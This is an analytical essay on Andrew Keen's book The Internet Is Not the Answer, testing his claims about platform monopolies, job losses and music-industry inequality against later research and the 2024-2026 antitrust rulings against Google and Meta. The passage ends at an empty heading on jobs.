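# Andrew Keen's "The Internet Is Not the Answer": its case against the winner-take-all internet, and his later warnings about AI

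## What does the book claim, and whom was Keen answering?

*The Internet Is Not the Answer* is a critique of the digital economy by Andrew Keen, a British-American entrepreneur and writer. Atlantic Monthly Press published it in January 2015. Keen argues that the internet has done roughly the opposite of what its promoters said it would. He says that a few companies hold most of the wealth and power it generates, that it destroys more jobs than it creates, and that it widens the gap between rich and poor.

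Keen was once an internet enthusiast himself. He grew up in north London, studied history there and political science at Berkeley, taught at universities in Massachusetts, and in 1995 founded Audiocafe, an online music company in Silicon Valley. Intel and the software firm SAP invested in it, but it folded in April 2000. John Naughton, who reviewed the new book for the Observer, recalls in *Keen still has his edge* (2015), on his blog Memex, that Keen "saw the light before many of us". In *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007) Keen attacked the enthusiasm for blogs, wikis and home-made video, which he thought would put professional journalists and musicians out of business. In *Digital Vertigo* (2012) he argued that social networks deprived their users of privacy and solitude. But he never left the industry. In a March 2015 interview with the American radio programme Here & Now, carried on the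 website of the public station KGOU (2015), he said he still lived in Silicon Valley and had a start-up there called Future Cars.

### The promise

Keen calls his opponents "evangelists". In the book's preface, which KGOU reprinted, he describes them only by type (billionaires, social media marketers, "network idealists") and says they believe the internet "democratizes the good and disrupts the bad". When The Saturday Evening Post asked him in *The Internet Has Failed Us* what the original promise had been, he said the network was supposed to get rid of gatekeepers and national boundaries and so change society for the better.

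People did make such hopeful claims about the internet. In 1996, after Congress passed a law to regulate pornography online, the activist John Perry Barlow wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told governments to leave the network alone and described a realm where anyone could speak without fear. Keen has included himself among the hopeful. In a 2018 article from SMU, a Singapore university, he said "we thought" the internet would give every entrepreneur a level playing field. Prospect's essay *The "virtual community"* traces this optimism to an odd alliance of former hippies and libertarian pundits. Both groups wanted the internet to "flatten" the world, meaning make it fairer, and the ex-hippies sincerely expected private capital to carry out their plans. Some of their vocabulary came from Howard Rheingold, who popularised the phrase "virtual community".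 The journalist Thomas Friedman later came up with the same flat-world image for his book on globalisation.

Fred Wilson, a venture capitalist at the New York firm USV, describes the economic version of the promise in *Platform Monopolies*, a post on the blog AVC. He writes that the internet is a marketplace that over time removes the need for a middleman. A knitter who used to sell a hat for $10 to a boutique, which resold it for $25, can now sell it directly on the craft site Etsy and keep about $23. The evangelists described a world in which this happened in every trade. But Wilson adds that the internet is also a network, and that its leading companies tend to become monopolies. Keen told Here & Now that he quotes Wilson and another investor, Mike Moritz, in the book as winners who are as worried as he is.

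### How a small lead becomes a monopoly

Keen calls the result a winner-take-all economy, a term that was about twenty years old when he used it. The economists Robert H. Frank and Philip J. Cook published *The Winner-Take-All Society* in 1995. In an ordinary labour market, their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* explains, a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 per cent more than a colleague who assembles 100. In a winner-take-all market, one or a few top performers receive most of the reward even if they are only slightly better than the rest. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of Frank and Cook's book, identifies two features of such a market: pay depends on relative performance, and the rewards go to very few people.

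Most of Frank and Cook's examples are older than the web. The printing press let a few gifted storytellers displace the ones in each village, and recorded music did something similar to local musicians. They also point to lower trade barriers and to English as the common language of business. If these markets were already spreading before much commerce took place online, the internet could have sped up the process Keen criticizes but could not have started it.

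The argument also depends on the concepts of platforms and network effects. A platform is a company that connects people, such as buyers and sellers or drivers and passengers, and sets the terms on which they deal. A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which favours whichever service is already largest.

Suppose two second-hand marketplaces with equally good software open in the same town, and after a month one has 52 users and the other 48. A newcomer who wants the most buyers joins the larger one. If the next 900 people all do the same, the site that led by four users ends up with 952 out of 1,000, about 95 per cent of the market. This is an extreme case. If newcomers split in proportion to size, 52 to 48, the shares would on average stay the same, and if people can easily use both sites, the smaller one may survive. A network effect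 leads to dominance only where the larger service attracts a more than proportional share of newcomers and using two services is inconvenient.

The evangelists relied on the same mechanism. In Keen's summary of their case, each person who joins the internet makes it more valuable for everybody, "a magically virtuous circle". He accepts that people keep joining, but disagrees with the evangelists about who collects the value.

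### The argument, step by step

Keen begins with the public money behind the internet. His first chapter, partly reproduced in Perlego's preview of *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, goes back to 1940, when the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wanted to help anti-aircraft guns track German bombers over London. Wiener's colleague Vannevar Bush ran a government committee that brought thousands of scientists into war research, and in 1945 Bush imagined a desk-sized machine for storing and linking documents. The engineers who later built the network relied on the US defence department, as Prospect also notes. Keen returns to this history at the end of the book. Ambyo, in a review headed *Keen, Andrew*, reports his conclusion that government and public support made the internet possible, and that people who want to "disrupt the disruptors" should start from that fact.

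For years the network served academics and researchers, and its rules all but outlawed commerce. In 1991 the US government opened it to private enterprise. *The great internet swindle*, the Guardian's 2015 interview with Keen (copy on the site News Sniffer), quotes a Californian venture capitalist who called what followed "the largest creation of legal wealth in the history of the planet".

The new investors were looking for monopolies. Keen told the Guardian that Uber wants to be the transport monopoly, Airbnb the hospitality monopoly and TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, the labour monopoly: "These are all, ultimately, monopoly plays". Wilson has written much the same about his own firm, which makes Keen's claim harder to dismiss as exaggeration. In *Platform Monopolies*, he says that backing networks that can become dominant through network effects "is our playbook at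 USV", and in AVC's *Winner Takes Most* he lists the results: Google in search, Amazon in shopping, Facebook in social media and Uber in ride-hailing. Wilson thinks investors can also undo such positions, and his firm was funding challengers to Amazon and Uber, but Keen has much less faith in that approach.

Keen attributes one firm's dominance in each field to network effects combined with the absence of borders. A shop or a taxi company serves a town, but a website can serve nearly everyone, so there is less room for a local second-best. He described the internet to the Guardian as "a pure, frictionless, borderless economy" and said its structure "lends itself to monopolies". On his account, the evangelists assumed that because the network has no centre, the economy built on it would have none either. *What's Wrong with the Internet?* (strategy+business, 2015) quotes his reply from the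 book that "distributed technology doesn't necessarily lead to distributed economics".

Keen says that nobody planned this. "There's no inevitable or conspiratorial logic here; no one really knew it would happen," he told the Guardian. This seems slightly at odds with his talk of monopoly plays, but the two can be reconciled, because each investor aimed to dominate one market and no one aimed at an economy made up of such markets. His claim that there was "no inevitable logic" is harder to reconcile with the structural account he gives immediately afterwards. If the internet's own properties favour monopoly, we should at least expect monopoly without intervention, and most of the book reads as if Keen believes that.

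Keen uses a lottery comparison to answer the objection that anyone can start a website. Anyone can buy a lottery ticket too, he said on Here & Now, so the playing field is level in that sense, but out of every million people who buy one, "only one will be the winner". The analogy goes further than Frank and Cook's argument, in which winners are usually a little better than losers, because a lottery winner is only lucky.

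Keen also objects to "free" services such as Google and Facebook, which earn their money from advertisers who pay for what the companies know about their users. He told The Saturday Evening Post that users do the manual labour by posting the photographs, telling the stories and handing over the data, and that venture capitalists call them "data factories". He describes free services as the internet's original sin, a description he borrows from Ethan Zuckerman, an MIT scholar and early internet idealist. Once people expect articles, songs and pictures for nothing, those who make them for a living lose their income, and Keen does not think anything has replaced it yet.

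Finally, the winners need few workers. By the figures Keen gave the Guardian, Google was worth more than seven times as much as General Motors, while General Motors employed nearly four times as many people. The book's best-known example contrasts Kodak's vanished workforce with Instagram's tiny one. An interviewer for Motherboard's *A New Book Claims the Internet Has Bred a Different Type of Capitalism* objected that the old industrial giants had also profited from a vast pool of labour. Keen agreed, but said they "also employed a workforce army", whereas an internet company can run on "a skeleton staff" because its users produce so much themselves. He dismissed the work that platforms do offer, such as driving for Uber, as "tasks, not jobs", with no security, pension or union.

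This last step is the weakest. A company with few employees does not by itself raise unemployment. If it makes things cheaper, customers can spend the savings elsewhere, and somebody has to supply what they buy. The Saturday Evening Post raised a version of this objection, asking Keen whether the Industrial Revolution had created many more jobs than it destroyed. He answered that technology was now "destroying far more" than it created and that doctors and lawyers would be next. He offered no figures there for this forecast.

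### How strong the claims are

The book claims that markets have concentrated, that jobs have vanished, and that the internet is to blame for both. Some of these claims could be true without the others. A single firm can come to dominate a market while total employment rises, and jobs can disappear for reasons unrelated to network effects.

Keen makes a strong causal claim in the preface, where he calls digital disruption "a principal cause of our structural unemployment crisis", meaning joblessness that comes from lasting change in what the economy needs rather than from a temporary slump. He also calls the internet "a central reason" for the gulf between rich and poor, which became "the central reason" by the time he spoke to The Saturday Evening Post. On Here & Now and to NBC Bay Area, he made the milder claim that the internet was "compounding" inequality, which could be true even if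 trade, tax policy or a financial crisis started the problem. The milder claim requires evidence that the internet made inequality worse, while the preface's claims require Keen to show that it outweighed most of the other causes. In the Saturday Evening Post interview, he instead blames "automation" for destroying jobs, which a factory robot can do without an internet connection.

Alongside its economic case, the book makes a cultural one. Keen writes in the preface that the internet has become a "panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. He also writes that it has empowered "the rule of the mob", driven women away with abuse and bred a "selfie-centered culture of voyeurism and narcissism". He told the Guardian that people online cluster in ever tighter circles of like-minded people and persecute strangers over remarks that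 people in a pub would forget in thirty seconds. Here too he softens his position in conversation, saying that the net did not make people angry but "has become the funnel for our anger".

### What Keen wants done

Keen wants the law to restrain the internet as it once restrained the robber barons, the American industrialists who built monopolies in oil, steel and railways in the late nineteenth century. He wants to force the network "out of its prolonged adolescence", a phrase that BookPage's *Taking control of the web* (2015) quotes from the book. The lawyers' society SCL lists the tools in its *Book Review*: competition law, stricter tax enforcement, more privacy law and strong unions. Keen denies that this would stifle innovation. He told NBC Bay Area that Microsoft "stymied innovation" in the 1990s until lawsuits weakened its dominance and made room for Google and Facebook, which now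 need the same treatment.

The concluding chapter also includes "voluntary, market-led solutions" and a "Bill of Responsibilities" for everyone who uses the network, though Techdirt complains in *The Many Confusions Of The Internet Is Not The Answer* (2015) that he works out the details of neither. In interviews, Keen said that people who valued their local bookshop should consider paying $25 for his book there instead of $15 on Amazon. He relies much more on the state, perhaps because one customer's extra $10 will not save a bookshop.

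He also wants to end the free business model. People pay for tea, clothes and petrol, he said on Here & Now, and they should pay for what they use online, so that artists can earn a living and companies have less reason to watch everyone. He cited Netflix and Spotify as a start, although strategy+business reports that in the book he rejects streaming services as an answer for musicians. Charging users would also do little about monopoly, since Amazon and Uber, two of his main targets, have always charged their customers. Payment might reduce surveillance, but the network effects would remain, and Keen's only remedy for those is regulation.

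In a 2015 review that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Attacking the excesses and distortions of the Internet*, Richard Waters of the Financial Times saw little appetite for regulation in the United States, though he noticed a backlash building in Europe. Keen added a chapter to the paperback on governments' new interest in regulating internet companies. That edition came out in Britain in November 2015 and, according to Grove Atlantic's page for *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, in the United States on 12 January 2016. Ben East, who reviewed it for The Observer (2015), describes the chapter as expressing hope that regulation "might actually be gaining some traction".

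## Do the book's examples hold up, and what did reviewers say?

Keen supports his claims about jobs and inequality mostly with stories and statistics from particular industries. He devotes a chapter to Kodak, which several reviewers criticized.

### Kodak and Instagram

The chapter is a lament for Rochester, the city in New York State where Eastman Kodak made its film and cameras. In 1989, the year Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, Kodak was worth $31 billion and employed 145,000 people, according to the Guardian interview on News Sniffer. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. A few months later Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 full-time employees, for $1 billion. Kodak in 1989 was worth about $214,000 per employee and Instagram about $77 million, some 360 times as much.

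Reviewers report the Kodak figures differently. Evan Selinger (2015), in *Blaming the Internet Is Not the Answer*, writes as if all 145,000 people had worked in Rochester. PopMatters' *History Works Against Andrew Keen's Latest Diatribe Against the Internet* gives 140,000 employees and $28 billion. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier used the same numbers when he compared Kodak with Instagram before Keen did. The blog emptywheel quotes and disputes Lanier's passage.

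The Progressive Policy Institute's *Disassembling Kodak* uses the company's annual reports to show that its workforce peaked at 145,000 worldwide in 1988, with 40 per cent outside the United States. That leaves about 87,000 employees in the United States. Rochester had around 62,000 Kodak workers in 1982, according to Atteridge and Strambo (2021) in *Closure of the Kodak plant in Rochester, United States*.

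The $31 billion figure is harder to date, but it probably comes from a later year than 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *What Will Develop a Better Kodak* reported that Kodak's shares reached their all-time high in February 1997. By 1998 the company had only 86,000 employees, according to The Week's *The rise and fall of Kodak*. Dividing $31 billion by that workforce gives about $360,000 per employee, and Instagram's value per employee was still more than 200 times as high.

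The ratio doesn't account for differences in what the two companies did. Kodak made nearly everything itself, down to the gelatine in the film and the screws in the cameras. Its payroll at the peak also covered a chemical business and a drug company, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak Forms Imaging Group for Key Units* explains. Instagram's 13 employees ran an app, while other companies made the phones and ran the data centres it needed. Selinger points out that phone manufacturing employs a huge, badly paid workforce in countries like China. A fair comparison would add some share of those workers to Instagram's side, which would shrink the gap a great deal, although jobs in Chinese factories don't help Rochester.

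The two values also measure different things. Kodak's was the stock market value of an established business that had $17 billion in sales and $1.4 billion in profit in 1988, while Instagram's was the price one buyer paid for an app with hardly any income. A commentary that Rollins College reproduces compares Facebook to a driver who can't change the fan belt and so buys a new engine. Value per employee is also a poor measure of whether a company is good for its workers. Kodak had 3,500 employees at the end of 2025 and a market value of $1.03 billion in May 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *Eastman Kodak Company (KODK)*. That is about $294,000 per employee, which is more than Keen's figures give for the much larger Kodak of 1989, before adjusting for inflation.

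PopMatters objects more simply that Instagram did not kill Kodak. Digital cameras removed the need for film, inkjet printers took much of the market for commercial prints, and phones replaced cheap cameras. Instagram came later and depended on these changes. The dates support this. Worldwide film sales peaked in 2001, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018), and Instagram appeared only in 2010. Kodak had already lost some 59,000 employees between 1988 and 1998. Not all of them lost their jobs, because Kodak spun off its chemical business and sold its drug company in 1994, as Forrester's *How (Not) To Evolve Your Business Model* recounts.

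Selinger, who teaches at Rochester Institute of Technology and lives nearby, has other complaints. Keen is angry that Kodak's retired workers lost their pensions. Selinger is too, but he blames a country that gives people little public support when they stop working, and says the loss has "absolutely nothing to do with" the internet. He also finds it striking that Keen says so little about the decisions Kodak's managers made.

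In August 1989, when the web was still only a proposal, Kodak announced its fourth restructuring in six years and cut 4,500 jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Kodak Missed the Big Picture in Electronics* blamed the company's long neglect of electronics. Kodak had developed the technology for a videotape recorder in 1970 but dropped it as too expensive for a mass market. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, a former executive disputes the usual story that Kodak failed to see the digital threat, and says senior managers were well aware of it in the late 1990s. Perhaps they could not find an equally profitable business to move into. That explanation still makes digital imaging the main threat.

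Finally, Selinger argues that the region recovered. Keen describes a downtown of boarded-up shops and homeless people pushing trolleys, while Selinger says many parts of the surrounding county are flourishing. The statistics support both. Kodak's local workforce fell from 62,000 in the 1980s to under 7,000 by 2012, yet total employment in the metropolitan area rose 21 per cent, from 414,400 in 1980 to 503,200 in 2010. These figures come from a New York Times report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Despite slide by its mainstay, company town avoids decay*. The university and its hospitals alone employed 20,000 people. But wages fell from well above the national average to below it, and Atteridge and Strambo found that the new jobs went mainly to skilled workers. Almost a third of the city's residents lived in poverty in 2016. Rochester is therefore poor evidence that jobs vanish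 for good, but better evidence of a widening gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

Keen's best reply is that Instagram stands for a whole group of companies. He also names Flickr and Facebook, and the internet surely helped digital photography spread. Kodak made money from prints, and people have less reason to print a picture they can send to a friend's phone. But this would make the internet only one of several causes of Kodak's fall, which is much less than the chapter asserts. Instagram's 13 employees are also not typical of the internet's winners. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, Amazon reached 100,000 employees in 17 years, while Kodak took 65.

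### Amazon and the shops

Keen criticizes Amazon for employing fewer people than the shops it replaces would have. He relies on figures from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American group that campaigns for independent local businesses. The group estimates that shops employ 47 people for every $10 million of sales, compared with 14 at Amazon, and that Amazon's growth eliminated about 27,000 jobs in 2012.

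The source is a short commentary, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *The Truth about Amazon and Job Creation* (2013), though the Guardian calls it a survey. The institute published it when President Obama was due to speak at an Amazon warehouse in Tennessee about middle-class jobs.

If $10 million of sales moves from shops to Amazon, the shops lose 47 jobs and Amazon adds 14, for a net loss of 33. At that rate, a loss of 27,000 jobs corresponds to about $8.2 billion in sales. According to the commentary, Amazon expanded its share of North American retail spending by $8 billion in 2012. So the estimate treats every dollar that Amazon gained as a dollar that other retailers lost.

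Some of those sales were probably new, such as books that no nearby shop would have stocked. Suppose only half of the $8 billion was taken from shops. Shops would lose 18,800 jobs and Amazon would still add 11,200, so the net loss would be 7,600 instead of roughly 27,000. The loss falls to zero if about 30 per cent of the $8 billion was taken from shops (14 divided by 47). The true share seems likely to have been well above that, so Keen is probably right that Amazon's growth reduced employment in retailing, though the size of the loss is much less certain.

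Prices also complicate the sum. A book that Amazon sells for $15 may replace one that a bookshop would have sold for $25, so a dollar gained by Amazon can cost the shops more than a dollar. But the customer then has $10 left to spend elsewhere, which the commentary doesn't count. The ratios are also rough. The 47 is an average across retailing, including shops selling goods that Amazon hardly sold, and the 14 excludes the outside carriers who delivered Amazon's parcels. Two years later the Institute for Local Self-Reliance was using 19 instead of 14, which would reduce the loss on $8 billion to 22,400 jobs.

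Later estimates are larger but share the same weakness. TriplePundit (2017) reports the institute's claim that Amazon had eliminated a net total of almost 149,000 jobs by the end of 2015. A handout from the American Booksellers Association, whose members compete with Amazon, gives a net loss of 135,973 retail jobs in 2014, on sales of $44.1 billion. That is about 31 jobs per $10 million, close to the institute's 33. The similarity does little to confirm the institute's figure, because the handout's estimate is also based on the shops that might have made Amazon's sales.

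Janelle Jones and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, found that when Amazon opens a warehouse, the host county gains roughly 30 per cent more warehousing jobs but no new jobs overall, as The Lowdown Blog (2018) reports. This undercuts the claim that Amazon brings jobs to a place, but it doesn't confirm a national loss, because a warehouse in one county can take customers from shops anywhere in the country.

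Jeremy Philips (2014), in *An Internet to love and hate*, asks whether any of this is the internet's fault, and whether Walmart or Nike are any different. On the institute's numbers, the difference is one of degree. The average of 47 already includes chain stores, and independent shops alone come out only somewhat higher, in the fifties, so Amazon's 14 is a much bigger drop. Still, a net loss of 27,000 jobs is tiny in a labour force of more than 150 million, and can't by itself support Keen's claim of a "structural unemployment crisis".

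### The top 1 per cent of musicians

Keen notes that in 2013 the top 1 per cent of artists received 77 per cent of all artists' income from recorded music. The National Interest's *Silicon Valley's Web of Lies* explains that he uses this figure to argue against the writer Chris Anderson, who had predicted that the internet would create a "long tail", a large market for niche music that shops had no room to stock.

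The number comes from MIDiA Research's *The Death of the Long Tail*. It is unclear what it measures, because Complex (2014) reports it as the share of the top 1 per cent of musical works, while Music Feeds' *Report Claims 1% Of Artists Account For 77% Of All Record Revenue* refers to artists, who can each have many works. Music Feeds quotes Mark Mulligan, the analyst behind the report, as saying that digital services increased the dominance of superstars. Mulligan also found that artists' share of total recorded-music income rose from 14 per cent in 2000 to 17 per cent in 2013.

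To blame the internet, Keen needs to know what the top 1 per cent of artists received before it, and nobody seems to have a comparable figure. The most thorough attempt to find one is a British government study (Intellectual Property Office, 2021). Its researchers bought streaming data for 2014 to 2020 and found that the top 1 per cent of artists accounted for 78 to 80 per cent of streams, with little change over time. They could not get equivalent data for the CD era, but they reported finding no evidence that recorded music had ever provided a substantial income for large numbers of musicians, even in the 1990s, when total revenues were higher.

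The economists Marie Connolly and Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1 per cent of artists took 26 per cent of concert revenue in 1982 and 56 per cent in 2003 (quoted in Econlib 2007). Keen uses the same research as further evidence of a winner-take-all economy. But the researchers date the change to the 1980s and 1990s, so much of it came before most people were online, and concert seats, unlike recordings, can't be downloaded. The figures fit Frank and Cook's older account of superstar markets better than Keen's.

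The top 1 per cent's share of income is also an unreliable measure when the number of artists is growing. If 1,000 musicians share $100, and the top ten take $40 and the next ninety take $37, the top 1 per cent has 40 per cent of the income. If 9,000 hobbyists then upload songs and earn nothing, the top 1 per cent becomes a hundred people with 77 per cent of the income, although nobody's earnings have changed. Something like this has certainly been happening, since musicians were uploading 60,000 tracks to Spotify every day by 2021, according to the University of Leeds' *Music streaming 'dominated by top artists'*.

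Spotify avoids the problem by counting a fixed number of stars. It says that the top 50 artists had nearly 25 per cent of US sales at the height of the CD and 13 per cent of US streams on its service in 2023. The company has an obvious interest in that comparison, and 50 artists is a very small group. MIDiA Research's *Music creator economy* finds that less than 3 per cent of artists still collect more than nine tenths of streaming royalties. Axios (2026) reports that streaming services now pay more musicians than ever, while the top artists keep the vast majority of the revenue. So Keen is right that the long tail did not displace the stars, but it is unknown whether the internet made them more dominant.

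Keen's claim that total music income fell is better supported. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Internet Is Not the Answer' challenges 'the centers of digital power'* quotes his claim that a $36 billion industry shrank to $16 billion within a decade because of file-sharing services like Napster. In the British study, the money that featured artists and studio producers received from sales, downloads and streams fell by 41 per cent in real terms between 2000 and 2019. The internet's role is much easier to see in this overall decline, because listeners could get for free what they used to buy.

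### What the reviewers thought

The book's publisher, Grove Atlantic, quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, who picked it as a book of the year in the New Statesman and called it "the most compelling, persuasive, and passionately negative thing" he had read on the subject. Michael Harris, in the Washington Post, found it "an enormously useful primer" for people with doubts about online life, and Naughton called it "pleasingly incisive". Publishers naturally pick the kindest lines, but much of this praise is for Keen's challenge to Silicon Valley's story about itself, which does not depend on the Kodak figures.

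Reviewers disagreed about Keen's research. The San Francisco Chronicle admired the roughly forty pages of endnotes. In the Los Angeles Times review *Andrew Keen rages against the machine*, Andrew Leonard complained that Keen drew almost entirely on secondary sources and never dug deep enough. The Amazon estimate illustrates Leonard's complaint, because Keen repeats the result without testing the assumption behind it.

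Keen's remedies disappointed even sympathetic readers. Kirkus Reviews called them "scaled down and conventional", citing his suggestion of technology sabbaths alongside regulation. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer, who liked the book, thought more government intervention and a change of culture in Silicon Valley were the least anyone could do. Neither comment affects his account of the problem, since he could be right about monopoly and still have no good plan for dealing with it.

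Philips, a venture investor at Spark Capital, argues that Keen ignores what consumers gain. Digital books are cheaper and reach more readers, and phones have made photography free and easy for millions of people who would never have bought much film. Keen told the Guardian that "we're not just consumers. We're citizens, too". That is a fair answer on monopoly and working conditions, but a weaker one on living standards, because the book also says that the digital revolution is making most people poorer. To defend that claim, Keen would have to weigh consumers' gains against lost wages, and he doesn't. Christine Rosen, who reviewed the book favourably in The National Interest, adds that people choose these services, "often thoughtlessly, but enthusiastically nonetheless".

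Only Leonard's main objection challenges the thesis itself. He argues that globalisation, deregulation and political dysfunction began long before Mark Zuckerberg reached Silicon Valley and are "more fundamentally responsible" for economic injustice than networks are. If he is right, the internet is not the "principal cause" that Keen calls it in his preface, and better examples would not save the claim. But Leonard gives no figures for how much each cause contributes, so he shows that Keen has not proved the strong claim, not that it is false. He also grants that "a good argument can be made" that Silicon Valley is making inequality worse, so he hardly disagrees with the milder claim Keen makes in interviews.

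## What has happened to market power, jobs and inequality since 2015?

Leonard's objection is about the whole economy, so stories about Kodak or Instagram can't settle it. Economists and courts have produced much better evidence than Keen had in 2015, though most of it isn't about the internet alone.

### Market power

The best-known research on concentration began as an attempt to explain why American workers were receiving a smaller share of national income. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017) proposed that sales were shifting to "superstar firms", highly productive companies that take a large share of their industry's sales with relatively little labour. Suppose one firm pays its workers $70 of every $100 of value it adds and a more productive competitor pays $50. If each adds half the industry's value, workers receive 60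 per cent of it. If the more productive firm grows to four fifths of the industry, they receive 54 per cent, although neither firm has changed the share it pays them.

For the final version, published in 2020, Autor and colleagues followed individual firms in the US Economic Census from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' average share of an industry's sales rose from about 15 to 30 per cent in retailing, and from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing. Labour's share fell most in industries where concentration rose most, largely because sales shifted between firms. This looks much like Keen's economy of huge companies with very few employees, but the trend begins in 1982, and the paper's explanation allows for globalisation as well as technology.

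Economists have since mostly confirmed that concentration rose nationally, but they disagree about what this means. Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2020), accept that efficient firms were winning customers in the 1990s but blame barriers to competition for much of the concentration that followed. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter, in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021), found that local markets had become less concentrated. When a chain opens in a town with one shop, national concentration rises but local concentration falls. However, Autor, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen found in 2023, using data up to 2017, that sales had also become more concentrated within a given industry and county.

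*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), by Spencer Yongwook Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, reports that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by the 2010s. This is the hardest finding to reconcile with Keen's case, because most of the increase happened before the web existed, though the internet may have added to it.

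None of this shows whether a particular internet company is a monopoly, which was Keen's main concern. American courts have now considered that question for Google and for Meta, which owns Facebook. A monopoly is not illegal in itself under US law, so the government has to prove both that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by some means other than outcompeting its rivals.

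#### Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make its search engine the default (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Mehta also found that Google had a monopoly in the text advertisements that accompany search results, but he rejected the government's claim that it monopolised search advertising as a whole.

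The ruling supports Keen's description of the market better than his explanation of it. Even Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs on the government's side, says Google first won its users with a better product. And if the internet's structure were enough to protect the winner, it is hard to see why Google would pay Apple $20 billion a year. Perhaps the payments protected an advantage of scale, since a search engine can use past searches to improve its results, but it was the contracts that were illegal.

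The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He cited the harm a payment ban would do to companies like Apple and the new competition Google faced from AI. Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google told the same court that it had competed on the merits, MediaPost reported in October 2026. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

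The advertising case concerns the software behind the display advertisements on news sites and other web pages. Publishers use a Google product called DFP to manage the space they sell, and Google's exchange, AdX, connects them with advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google held illegal monopolies in both kinds of product and had forced publishers to take DFP to get proper access to AdX. The government failed to prove that Google had a third monopoly, in tools for advertisers, or that its purchases of the advertising firms DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive.

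Brinkema also declined to break Google up. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported her initial two-page decision on 2 September 2026, and her full opinion became public two weeks later. She called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the order instead requires Google to connect both products to Prebid, an open-source system for auctioning advertising space, and requires AdX to send live bids to publishers who use a competitor's software. The order also covers data-sharing and forbids Google from favouring itself in the bidding. The department called this a significant victory, but Vaheesan thinks it leaves Google with the products it used to break the law. Google has appealed in this case as well, judging by Law360's *Daily Mail,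 Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

Investors seem to agree with Vaheesan. ABC News put the value of Google's parent company at $4.11 trillion, up 45 per cent since Mehta's decision on remedies. But the Microsoft case, which was Keen's own model, didn't end in a breakup either. In 2001 an appeals court threw out the order to split Microsoft, and the company accepted rules on its conduct instead. If Keen is right that those lawsuits made room for Google, then conduct rules can work, and it is too early to say that Mehta's have failed.

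#### Meta and Amazon

The government lost its case against Meta outright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, sued in December 2020, alleging that the company had bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 to eliminate competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

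The FTC's case against Meta depended almost entirely on which apps counted as competitors. The FTC described a market for "personal social networking" that contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Judge Boasberg's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) rejects that market as out of date. Americans now spend only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. They mostly watch short videos by strangers, chosen by an algorithm, much as they would on TikTok. Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent on these apps when TikTok and YouTube were included. Its share without YouTube was 54 per cent, down from 58 per cent in 2022, and courts have rarely found monopoly power at that level.

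Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, and he didn't decide whether it had one in the past. He also didn't rule on whether the purchases were anticompetitive, although Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) says he found that they didn't break the law. The FTC maintains that Meta has held an illegal monopoly for more than a decade, and in October 2026 it was still asking an appeals court to revive the case, as MediaPost reported.

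TikTok does not fit Keen's theory well. It reached the United States only in 2018, when most Americans already used Facebook, and by early 2025 it had more than 170 million monthly users there. A newcomer to Facebook needs friends who already use it, but TikTok recommends videos based on what each person likes to watch, so a new user can enjoy it without knowing anybody. The network effect that protected Facebook mattered much less once people wanted a different product. But YouTube belongs to Google, so three companies still take most of the time spent in Boasberg's market. That is more competition than Keen expected, though far from the level playing field that the evangelists promised.

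No court has yet decided whether Amazon is an illegal monopoly. The FTC and 17 states sued the company in September 2023, alleging that it punishes sellers for offering lower prices elsewhere and pushes them into buying its delivery services. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* lists the Amazon and Apple trials as still to come and counts three government attempts to break up large technology companies, all unsuccessful.

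Keen's claim about concentration has held up for search and advertising software, though the appeals could change that. It remains disputed for social media and untested in court for Amazon. His stronger suggestion, that the internet turned the whole economy into winner-take-all markets, doesn't fit the long history of concentration very well.

### Jobs

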